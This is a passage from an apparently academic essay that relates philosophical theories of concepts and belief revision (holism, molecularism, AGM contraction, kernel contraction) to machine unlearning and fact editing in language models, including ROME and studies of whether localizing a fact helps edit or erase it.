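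This comparison resembles the strict definition of unlearning. If someone wanted Network B to unlearn that fish have eggs, the standard would be a network trained from scratch without that proposition, like Network A. The comparison shows that meeting this standard may involve changing weights everywhere, but not that it must. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks that had learned exactly the same propositions could also differ throughout. The comparison also doesn't rule out a small change that would make Network B forget only that fish have eggs.

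Network A also correctly classified propositions it had not been trained on. Its training included the propositions that dogs have legs and that both dogs and cats have fur, paws and fleas, but nothing about whether cats have legs. When Ramsey and colleagues tested it on two new propositions, it classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all differ from one another in four digits, so the network had to learn from the other propositions that cats are more like dogs than like fish. Two correct answers from a tiny network don't prove much, but they illustrate how a network can infer a fact left out of its training from related facts.

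### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs in the everyday sense don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. They take no position on whether human memory does work like that. So when critics said that such networks could never learn a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand, Ramsey and colleagues could reply that this didn't affect their argument. Language models, which are also networks, have since learned far more than that.

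Other critics suggested that the network might store its propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory where casual inspection wouldn't find it, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they think the critics need to show that it is likely. Experiments can now investigate this question in language models.

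One suggestion was that the belief is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network receives a proposition. But only one such pattern can exist at a time, while people hold many beliefs they aren't currently thinking about, such as that kangaroos are marsupials. Another suggestion was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when it's dry. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so they aren't separate enough for Clouseau's belief about the train to be active while his belief about the hotel is not.

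The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a different test, on which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons. Clouseau may have relied only on the train, but had he not known about it, he would have thought of the hotel and reached the same conclusion. In the same paper, Stich comes to doubt that mistakes in our everyday understanding of the mind could show that beliefs don't exist.

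Egan's main objection is that a belief can be distinct even if no part of the network is devoted to it alone. The gene for sickle cell anemia has a distinct effect on the body, and nobody concludes that it doesn't exist just because the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Clapin (1991), in *Connectionism isn't magic*, similarly argues that everyday psychology can survive even if nobody can pick out symbols inside the network. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. But one can question whether the parts that act separately are really distributed.

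Egan seems to be right that separate beliefs don't require separate parts. But even if Network B has a distinct belief that fish have eggs, an engineer who wants to remove it still has to find a change to the weights that spares the rest. The networks also don't settle whether holism about concept identity is true, because they concern how beliefs are stored. An atomist could accept everything Ramsey and colleagues say about weights and still hold that the concept DOG gets its meaning from its relation to dogs.

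### Meaning from patterns of use

Language models give holists a more direct argument. Their designers rely on the distributional hypothesis, which says that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, explain it with invented counts of how often some words occur near others:

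| Word | Near "bark" | Near "paws" | Near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 77 | 50 | 3 |
| "cat" | 4 | 48 | 2 |
| "bird" | 10 | 0 | 47 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space. A common measure of how similar two vectors $u$ and $v$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For counts like these, it ranges from 0, for words that share no surroundings, to 1, for words whose surroundings have the same proportions. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

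The table's row for "dog" consists entirely of relations to other words, so if the row represents what the word means, the meaning depends on those other words. Deleting "bark" makes "dog" and "cat" near-synonyms, raising their similarity above 0.999, because "bark" was almost all that distinguished them. With tens of thousands of columns instead of three, deleting "bark" would matter much less, though it would still change the similarities a little.

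Newer systems learn their vectors by predicting missing words instead of counting neighbors. Language models also adjust a word's vector to the surrounding text each time it occurs, so "glass" gets different vectors in a passage about a bar and one about a greenhouse. Grindrod and colleagues argue that these changes refine the same basic idea. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) also classes the distributional hypothesis as a holistic approach, and *Meaning Holism* now includes distributional theories among those that lead to holism.

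That doesn't settle what words mean. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that a word's meaning may determine which words appear near it, rather than the reverse. People may write "dog" near "bark" because of what the two words already mean, in which case the model is reconstructing meanings from the patterns they produce in text. An atomist would say that this is what happens, and that the patterns exist because dogs bark.

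Research on the internal workings of language models has produced a newer challenge to holism. Engineers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce a model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time, out of thousands or even millions. Many of these units, called features, respond to something recognizable, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. So perhaps the vector for "king" is a sum of features like "royal", "masculine" and "leader", and gets its meaning from these parts rather than from its relations to other words.

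Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, doubts that the features autoencoders find are parts of word meanings. If someone printed every English word on a sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical. Many words could be rebuilt from a common stock of strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. The features he examined also look unlike basic ingredients of meaning. Some respond to roofs, air conditioning or pilot credentials. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the most active feature was one for the word "grow", which hardly breaks the meaning into simpler parts. Some autoencoders also have up to 34 million features, far more than there are words to explain. Grindrod concludes that the holistic picture still stands, provided that the features are countable.

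### Similar enough

On a strict holist theory, the two hikers seem not to disagree about rattling snakes. Holists such as Gilbert Harman, Block and Paul Churchland reply that the hikers' meanings differ but are very similar, and that similar meanings are enough for people to communicate, disagree and change their minds.

Block compares this with degrees of belief. Someone may be almost sure of each of a hundred statements and still doubt that all hundred are true. She would seem to contradict herself if belief were all or nothing, but not if it comes in degrees. Block suggests treating sameness of meaning as a matter of degree too, although he concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are.

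Fodor and Lepore think this reply is circular. The reply is that two people's concepts of a cat are similar because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share those beliefs only if they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", and strict holists deny that they do. One way out is to compare beliefs by what they refer to, so that two people share a belief about pets if their words pick out the same animals. This works only if reference doesn't depend on the whole web, so a holist who takes this way out relies on an idea from atomism.

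Churchland offered a geometrical answer, representing the activity of a group of neurons as a point in space and measuring similarity by the distance between points. Fodor and Lepore objected that this distance depends on the dimensions of the space. Two words may be close together in one space and far apart in another, and people with different brains may not have spaces with the same number of dimensions. In 1998 Churchland responded with a mathematical way of comparing such spaces.

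Grindrod and colleagues answer by comparing a word's neighbors rather than its position. Rotating the whole space moves every point but leaves the distances between points the same. If "know" has the same hundred nearest neighbors in two models, Grindrod and colleagues take this as evidence that both models represent it in much the same way, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Similarly, Networks A and B might both place DOG nearer to CAT than to FISH, despite their different weights.

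They tested how stable such neighbors are by counting words in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words) and then adding an Ernest Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words. Stein uses "glass" twice and Hemingway uses it five times, in a café. The nearest neighbors of "glass" changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway three times. Every similarity score listed for "know" changed slightly, but its nine nearest neighbors and their order stayed the same.

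We can also read the experiment in reverse, as a small case of data filtering. Leaving Hemingway's story out of the combined text changes "glass" a great deal and "know" hardly at all. Every word changes, as a holist would expect, but most change very little.

A larger test gave a similar result. Grindrod and colleagues trained one model on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same text plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adds about 21 million words. The word "can" had the same ten nearest neighbors in both models, though the last two changed places. "Atomism", which occurs nine times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the encyclopedia, kept seven of its ten. Some of the change may be due to chance, since this kind of training gives somewhat different results each time, even on the same text.

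It remains unclear how similar two people's meanings must be for them to communicate. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. A host might ask whether you like peas, and you say yes but are then served marrowfat peas, which you don't like. You and the host meant different things by "peas" all along, but the difference caused no problem until the meal. *Meaning Holism* gives an example with even less similarity, in which a lifelong resident of Omaha and someone who has never been there can both talk about the city, although they may share almost no beliefs about it.

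### Which version can be tested

Under strict holism, editing a model so that it treats Lyon as the capital of France changes every concept in the model, including BELGIUM, TUESDAY and UNLESS. So does correcting the height of the Eiffel Tower by a centimeter. Nothing in the retain set could stay exactly as it was, so every removal method would fail, whether it made a careful edit or wrecked the model.

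No experiment could support or refute this claim. Even if the edited model answered every unrelated question exactly as before, a strict holist could say that its words now meant something slightly different, and further questions could not disprove it.

A graded holism does make predictions. It says that a concept changes more as it loses more of its links, or more important ones. Lewis suggested a version with a threshold. If three inferences are closely tied to a word, $A$, $B$ and $C$, then its meaning is whatever fits most of them:

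$$(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge C) \vee (B \wedge C)$$

A concept defined this way could survive losing any one of the three inferences, but not two. Without a threshold, the concept would fade gradually, as Mrs. T's belief about McKinley may have.

Researchers can look for evidence of graded holism by removing a concept from a model and measuring how much performance drops on near and distant concepts. If a model that had lost PARIS did worse on questions about Belgium but not about days of the week, that would fit graded holism, though an atomist could attribute it to entanglement.

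## The middle view: some neighbors must go, most may stay

Lewis's threshold picks out a few inferences that matter especially to a word. Molecularists hold that only those few matter. On their view, KILL depends on CAUSE and DIE, so someone who lost DIE would also lose KILL. KILL doesn't depend on her other beliefs about killing, so she can learn that Brutus killed Caesar, or that foxes sometimes kill more hens than they can eat, without any change in KILL.

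### A short list of links

Molecularism avoids one problem with atomism and another with holism. Atomism allows a thinker to have RED without COLOR, which Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, notes has made it seem implausible to many. A molecularist can tie RED to COLOR. Molecularism also avoids the objection about learning a language that the British philosopher Michael Dummett raised against holism. A child can learn CAUSE and DIE, then KILL, and continue to learn about killing after that.

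The list of required links can be very short. On Christopher Peacocke's account, having the concept AND means finding three inferences compelling: from "It's cold and wet" to "It's cold", from "It's cold and wet" to "It's wet", and from "It's cold" and "It's wet" together to "It's cold and wet". The thinker's other beliefs about the weather don't matter.

The links also need not form a definition. RED depends on COLOR, but it is hard to see what one could add to COLOR to get RED, except RED itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) observes. Devitt's 1996 chapter, *A Critique of the Case for Semantic Holism*, calls the opposite of holism "localism". Extreme localism denies that any inference helps constitute meaning. Devitt defends a more moderate form, on which a few inferences may.

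If KILL depends on DIE but DIE doesn't depend on KILL, an engineer could in principle remove KILL from a model and leave DIE as it was, but removing DIE would also affect KILL. The easiest concepts to remove cleanly would be those that few others depend on. However, a model that still had CAUSE and DIE could combine them into a concept close to KILL. The two concepts would differ slightly, since a judge who paroles a murderer may cause a death without killing anyone.

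### Dictionary or encyclopedia

A molecularist has to say which inferences are essential to a concept. The traditional answer is the analytic ones. "All pediatricians are doctors" is analytic, because anyone who knows what the words mean can see that it is true. "All pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on what pediatricians earn. Similarly, the meaning of "kill" lets us infer "Sikes is dead" from "Holmes killed Sikes", but not "Watson is dead".

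Gottlob Frege made the idea more exact. For him, a sentence is analytic if exchanging synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, which is a sentence that stays true whatever we put in place of its non-logical words. "All doctors who specialize in children are doctors" is a truth of logic, and replacing its non-logical words gives other true sentences, such as "All cats that chase mice are cats". "All pediatricians are doctors" is not a truth of logic, because replacing its non-logical words can give "All mice are cats", which is false. But it becomes one if we replace "pediatricians" with its definition, so it is analytic.

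This relies on the notion of a synonym. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that attempts to explain that notion lead back to analyticity, which it was supposed to explain. He also rejected defining an analytic sentence as one whose denial contradicts itself, because he thought analyticity and self-contradiction were "the two sides of a single dubious coin".

Quine later asked a simpler question, which was what we add to the observation that everybody firmly believes "Pediatricians are doctors" when we call it analytic, or true by meaning alone. Nobody doubts that there have been black dogs either, yet nobody thinks this is true by meaning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards Quine's question as the one that still troubles defenders of the analytic-synthetic distinction.

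Someone could stipulate that "schmuncle" means unmarried uncle, which would seem to make "A schmuncle is an uncle" analytic, or true by meaning. Quine replied that a sentence keeps no special status from having started as a stipulation. Newton could have defined force by $F = ma$, and whether we should accept that definition would still depend on how well the surrounding physics worked. Hilary Putnam described how physicists revised the definition of kinetic energy after Einstein. Quine compared choosing some sentences of a theory as its postulates to choosing some towns in Ohio as starting points for a journey.

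Fodor and Lepore used Quine's argument against molecularism. They argued that without a principled way to separate the inferential links a concept needs from the rest, the list of necessary links grows until it includes every inference, and molecularism becomes holism. A developer who wanted a model to lose most of what it knows about killing but keep the concept KILL would face the same difficulty. If Quine is right, the developer could only choose arbitrarily which facts have to stay.

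### How molecularists reply

Block argued, using baldness as an example, that a blurred line can still separate clear cases. Devitt pointed out that even "All bachelors are unmarried" isn't true by meaning alone. It is true partly because "unmarried" applies to everyone "bachelor" applies to, and partly because everyone who is unmarried is unmarried, which is not a fact about words. So even if Quine is right that no sentence is true by meaning alone, the link to "unmarried" could still help fix what "bachelor" means.

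Boghossian (1996), in *Analyticity Reconsidered*, contests the widespread belief that Quine destroyed the distinction. In another paper, he finds it surprising that so many philosophers side with Quine on this point, because he doubts that many of them accept Quine's more radical doctrine that there is no fact about which translation of a language is right. Rejecting the distinction without accepting that doctrine does look awkward. If there are facts about what words mean, there should presumably be facts about which words mean the same, and Frege's definition needs little more than that.

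*Meaning Holism* reports that philosophers have grown more confident in recent decades that some version of the distinction will work, although it remains controversial. It may be harder to find inferences that everyone who has a concept accepts. Tyler Burge and Timothy Williamson have argued that people can coherently doubt the proposed ones. Christians, for example, believe that the Romans killed Jesus and that he is alive, and they mean the same by "kill" as everyone else. A molecularist can say that "killed" implies "died" rather than "is dead", but may have to revise the inference again if another exception turns up.

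Akeel Bilgrami suggested letting the list of beliefs that matter change with the occasion. When a host offers you sugar for your coffee, the only beliefs that matter are that sugar is sweet and has a certain color, texture and taste. You and the host probably share those, so you mean the same thing by "sugar" here, even if your other beliefs about it differ. But suppose two people believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant. On Bilgrami's view, the answer "sugar" would have to be right, although some sugar comes from beets.

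Molecularism survives these arguments, I think it is fair to say of the debate as a whole, only by giving up a sharp list.

### Holism without instability

In Jackman's moderate holism, a concept depends on all of a thinker's beliefs, but most changes of belief leave it the same, just as one vote rarely changes the winner of an election. Let $B$ be everything a person believes and $m(B)$ be what she means by "elephant". Radical holism makes $m$ one-to-one, so $m(B) = m(B')$ only if $B = B'$. In moderate holism, $m$ is many-to-one, and a great many different sets of beliefs give "elephant" the same meaning.

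Jackman illustrates how $m$ might work with the principle of charity, under which a speaker's words refer to whatever makes as many of her beliefs true as possible, with central beliefs counting for more than peripheral ones. Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice, and Mary does not. Elephants still fit each person's beliefs best, so both mean elephants by "elephant" and can disagree about whether elephants fear mice.

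The weighting is essential, as the case of a man who regularly mistakes salamanders for lizards shows. More of his remarks would be true if his word "lizard" meant lizard-or-salamander. But it matters more to him that all lizards are reptiles and that he uses the word as zoologists do. So his word means lizard, and he is wrong about the salamanders. This gives the holist an answer to the disjunction problem, which causal theories have struggled with. The answer relies on the principle of charity, which philosophers have criticized heavily and Jackman doesn't try to defend fully.

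The approach works best if meaning depends partly on things, such as elephants, that are outside the thinker and stay the same when beliefs change. Jackman accepts that theories of purely internal content, such as Block's, tend to make meanings unstable.

Moderate holism fits the case of Mrs. T, whose belief about McKinley seemed to survive her smaller memory losses. It also removes the main reason to think holism rules out removal, since a model could lose a fact about elephants without changing ELEPHANT. Molecularism makes a similar prediction, but it specifies a few links that a concept can't lose. On moderate holism, the model could lose almost any single link but not most of them, and the theory provides no way to work out in advance how many it could lose.

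### Giving up one belief

How much a thinker must give up to stop believing one thing is a separate question of logic, and it arises for atomists and holists alike. The standard treatment is AGM, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing a rule achieves little if the remaining rules still imply it.

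The AGM model represents beliefs as sentences. For any set of sentences $A$, $\mathrm{Cn}(A)$ is the set of everything that follows logically from $A$. A belief set $K$ already contains all its own consequences, so $K = \mathrm{Cn}(K)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways of changing it:

- Contraction takes out a sentence $p$ and leaves a belief set $K \div p$.
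- Expansion adds $p$ and whatever then follows: $K + p = \mathrm{Cn}(K \cup \{p\})$.
- Revision makes room for $p$ before adding it, by first taking out its negation: $K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$. This is roughly what an ideal knowledge edit would do.

Suppose Nadia believes that the café is open ($a$) and that if the café is open, Marco is at work ($a \to b$). She therefore believes that Marco is at work ($b$). Now she has to stop believing $b$ without coming to believe that it is false. Because $b$ follows from her other two beliefs, she must also give up $a$ or $a \to b$, and logic alone doesn't determine which. She will probably give up $a$ if she doubts the opening hours, and she will give up $a \to b$ if she hears that Marco may have changed his shifts.

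Alchourrón and colleagues wanted the thinker to lose no more than necessary. They therefore considered the remainders, which are the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$. "Largest" means that putting back any other sentence from $K$ would make $p$ follow again. If $a$ and $b$ are the only matters Nadia has sentences for, her belief set has two remainders:

$$K \bot b = \{\, \mathrm{Cn}(\{a\}),\ \mathrm{Cn}(\{a \leftrightarrow b\}) \,\}$$

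In the first, she still believes the café is open. In the second, she no longer believes that, but she believes the café is open if and only if Marco is at work. This includes both the conditional she started with and $b \to a$, that if Marco is at work then the café is open, which followed from her old belief that the café was open.

A selection function $\gamma$ picks the remainders that are most worth keeping, and the thinker retains whatever those have in common:

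$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \bot p)$$

This is partial meet contraction. If $\gamma$ always picks a single remainder, the thinker keeps too much. Nadia would have an opinion on every question her language can express, including ones she had never considered, if she then accepted that Marco is not at work. If $\gamma$ always picks all the remainders, she keeps too little, in this case only $b \to a$ and the truths of logic.

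Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up by ranking them by entrenchment, which is how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The thinker gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. A law of nature explains a great deal, so it usually ranks above a report of a single event. If $p$ implies $q$, then $p$ can't be more entrenched than $q$. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" can't be harder to give up than "France has a capital", because anyone who gave up the second would have to give up the first. Beyond such constraints, logic leaves room for judgment, so two sensible people may rank the same beliefs differently.

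### What a contraction has to satisfy

The 1985 paper also characterized partial meet contraction by six postulates, and proved that an operation satisfies all six exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. The most important for removal are these:

- Success: if $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(\varnothing)$, then $p \notin \mathrm{Cn}(K \div p)$. Unless $p$ is a truth of logic, it no longer follows from what remains.
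- Inclusion: $K \div p \subseteq K$. The thinker gains no new beliefs.
- Recovery: $K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$. If the thinker later accepts $p$ again, everything she lost comes back.

The other three require that the result contain all its logical consequences, that nothing change if $p$ was not there to begin with, and that logically equivalent sentences be treated the same.

Success requires much more than that the thinker no longer asserts $p$. Wu and colleagues define deep unlearning with the same structure, but use a chosen set of rules in place of $\mathrm{Cn}$.

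Inclusion fails when beliefs contain certain "if" sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hotel guest who believes that the man in the next room is totally deaf. When she gives up that belief, she gains a reason to believe that if she practices the trumpet at night, she will keep him awake.

Recovery is the most controversial. It is meant to prevent needless losses, and it works in simple cases, such as when someone loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket. But suppose a detective believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. She gives up the belief that he is a criminal, so she must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then she learns that George is a shoplifter. It follows that he is a criminal, and by Recovery she must again believe that he is a mass murderer. This happens because she kept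 the belief that if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer, which is a leftover like Nadia's $b \to a$.

Dropping Recovery while keeping the rest of the model has proved hard. The best-known attempt, severe withdrawal, makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. A scholar might believe that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under severe withdrawal there is at least one she cannot give up without also giving up the other.

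The AGM postulates don't protect unrelated beliefs either. They allow a thinker who learns something that contradicts her beliefs to throw away everything else she believes. Rohit Parikh showed in 1999 that an added condition can prevent this. His approach divides a belief set into parts that have no basic sentences in common, and confines each change to the parts it concerns. Every belief set has a unique finest division of this kind. Whether a sentence about Paris and one about Canberra fall into different parts depends on what else the thinker believes, since a single belief that connects the two cities and can't be split up would put them in the same part.

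### Beliefs that stand on their own

All the members of a belief set have the same status, although many are trivial. If someone believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, her belief set also contains the sentence that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. A belief base contains only the beliefs that a person holds independently, and the rest are derived from them. If a derived belief loses its support, it disappears automatically.

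The difference affects which beliefs remain after a removal. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also believes that Paris or Rome is, and holds the second belief only because of the first. If she gives up the first by contracting her belief set, she may keep the second, depending on what else she believes and what she selects. If she keeps it and then hears that Rome is not the capital, she would conclude that Paris is. If she instead contracted a belief base that contained the fact about Paris but nothing else that supported "Paris or Rome", she would lose both beliefs.

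Nadia's base contains only $\{a,\ a \to b\}$. To stop believing that Marco is at work, she can keep either sentence but not both. Suppose she keeps the conditional and later learns that Marco is at work. She doesn't have to conclude that the café is open, and she shouldn't, since he may be doing the accounts. Recovery therefore fails for belief bases, and the detective's problem with George need not arise.

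Two people can have the same belief set but different bases. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, no question about the party or Ms. Smith would have revealed this difference. If something similar is true of language models, two models could answer every question the same way and still react differently to the same removal.

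### Cutting every route

Partial meet contraction starts from what a thinker can keep. One can also start from what implies the target. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, defined a kernel for $p$ as a minimal set of beliefs that implies $p$, so that $p$ no longer follows if any member is missing. Take a base with five beliefs about Paris, and assume that nothing on the list can be in two cities at once:

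| Kernel for "Paris is the capital of France" | Beliefs it contains |
|---|---|
| The fact itself | Paris is the capital of France |
| Through the Eiffel Tower | The tower is in Paris; the tower is in the French capital |
| Through the president | The president lives in Paris; the president lives in the French capital |

As long as one kernel survives intact, the fact still follows. An incision function $\sigma$ therefore selects at least one belief from every kernel, and kernel contraction removes the selected beliefs and nothing else. Fermé, Saez and Sanz write the set of kernels as $A \perp\!\!\!\perp p$, where $A$ is the base. The two conditions on $\sigma$ are

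$$\sigma(A \perp\!\!\!\perp p) \subseteq \bigcup (A \perp\!\!\!\perp p), \qquad X \cap \sigma(A \perp\!\!\!\perp p) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every non-empty kernel } X,$$

and the result is $A \div p = A \setminus \sigma(A \perp\!\!\!\perp p)$.

In this example, the target fact must go, along with at least one of the two beliefs about the tower and at least one of the two about the president. There are four ways to do this while removing only three beliefs. With ten such pairs instead of two, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, each removing ten beliefs besides the target. So removing the target alone is often not enough, and there is rarely only one right choice of what else to remove.

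But the loss has a limit. By the first condition, an incision can cut only beliefs that belong to some kernel. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" belongs to none of the kernels in the table, so no kernel contraction of this base will remove it. However many kernels there are, removing one belief from each is enough. A thinker never has to give up all her beliefs to lose one of them, unless each of them implies the target on its own.

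Every partial meet contraction of a belief base is also a kernel contraction, but not vice versa. Hansson found in *Kernel contraction* that kernel contraction is better suited to repeated changes, which is an advantage if removal requests arrive one after another.

### Perfect reasoners and real ones

Contraction removes beliefs but not concepts. Every belief set contains all the truths of logic, including "If Paris is the capital of France, then Paris is the capital of France". So a thinker can still form thoughts about Paris, however many beliefs about it she gives up. Representing the loss of the concept PARIS would require changing the language in which the beliefs are written.

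The AGM model also assumes a perfect reasoner, who believes everything that follows from her beliefs, as no real person does. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading a belief set as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has noticed it. On this reading, Nadia could drop $b$, keep $a$ and $a \to b$, and spend the afternoon without thinking of Marco. She would still be committed to his being at work, and a friend could lead her back to that belief in one step. Success rules out this kind of removal, even though it might work for some time with a poor reasoner.

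At the same time, the postulates are too lenient about evidence that falls short of proof. Cutting every kernel removes any guarantee that Paris is the capital, but the postulates still let the thinker keep her beliefs about the embassies, which make it very likely. Replacing beliefs with probabilities doesn't solve this neatly. Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, can never lower a probability of 1, so someone certain of a fact couldn't use it to give up that fact.

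Finally, kernels consist of separate sentences that a thinker can keep or discard one at a time, but Ramsey and colleagues' Network A had no such sentences.

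## Can one fact be changed on its own?

If language models resembled Ramsey and colleagues' Network A, we would expect any change to a model's answers about the Space Needle to disturb its answers about other things. In 2022, researchers appeared to change only the answers about the Space Needle by altering one layer of a model. Others have since tested whether those researchers found where the model stores the fact, and whether the edited model makes the right inferences from the new fact.

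### Finding and rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, tiny by present standards. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". It processes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward module, which transforms the information at each word separately.

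To find out which of these parts matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model three times, a procedure they call causal tracing. First they run it normally and record its internal activity. Then they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third time, they add the noise again but restore the original activity $h$ at a single word in a single layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activity must carry information that the answer depends on. Its indirect effect is the probability it brings back:

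$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activity in layer 15 at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward modules mattered much more than attention at that position. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers act as a memory that takes in a representation of a subject and returns what the model has learned about it.

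If this is right, it should be possible to rewrite a single entry. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a matrix of weights $W$ in one middle layer as a lookup table. Each subject has a key $k$, and multiplying it by the matrix gives a value $v = Wk$, which represents the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging over short texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but still describe the Space Needle as the same sort of thing. Finally, it looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns this value and disturbs the other keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible:

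$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \ \text{ such that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The solution is $\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$, where $C = KK^T$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one. The method leaves other subjects unchanged only to the extent that their keys don't overlap with the Space Needle's key.

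Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL almost always assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, it assigned the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. When they instead used ordinary training to teach one layer the new statement, this figure fell to 40.4%.

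After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model also wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change, whereas two other editing methods made the model describe him as a medical scientist.

These results are good evidence that a fact can be changed on its own. But Meng and colleagues also report that their edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A person who came to believe the first sentence would hardly need to be taught the second.

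### Does it help to know where a fact is?

ROME is based on the assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

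Contrary to the assumption, Hase and colleagues found that edits to a given layer were not more successful for the facts that tracing finds there. At layer 6, stronger tracing results went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last.

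Hase and colleagues also tried to erase facts by making the true answer less probable, since location might matter more for erasing a fact than for replacing one. They tested three other variants of the task as well, and repeated the tests with other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

One suggestion is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information accumulates as text passes through the layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute without erasing it. If edits work like this, a successful one doesn't show that the original fact has been removed.

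Many recent unlearning methods change only the weights that seem to hold the target knowledge, in the hope of sparing the model's other knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* and concluded that locating and changing particular weights does not reliably remove the target knowledge.

However, these results might reflect poor methods of finding facts. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, and comparing methods would show only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training two models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random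 5% of the trainable weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the trainable weights.

They then tested three unlearning methods, using people from three of the groups as the forget set and people from the other three as the retain set. Their main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows more sign of deliberate change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the task was to forget email addresses, the most precise of the three methods scored 0.515 on the smaller model. Yet it was almost as good at stopping the model from giving the addresses as a fourth method, for which Boglioni and colleagues had specified where the addresses were. The fourth method scored 0.915 and did less damage to the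 model's general abilities, although its training procedure was very simple.

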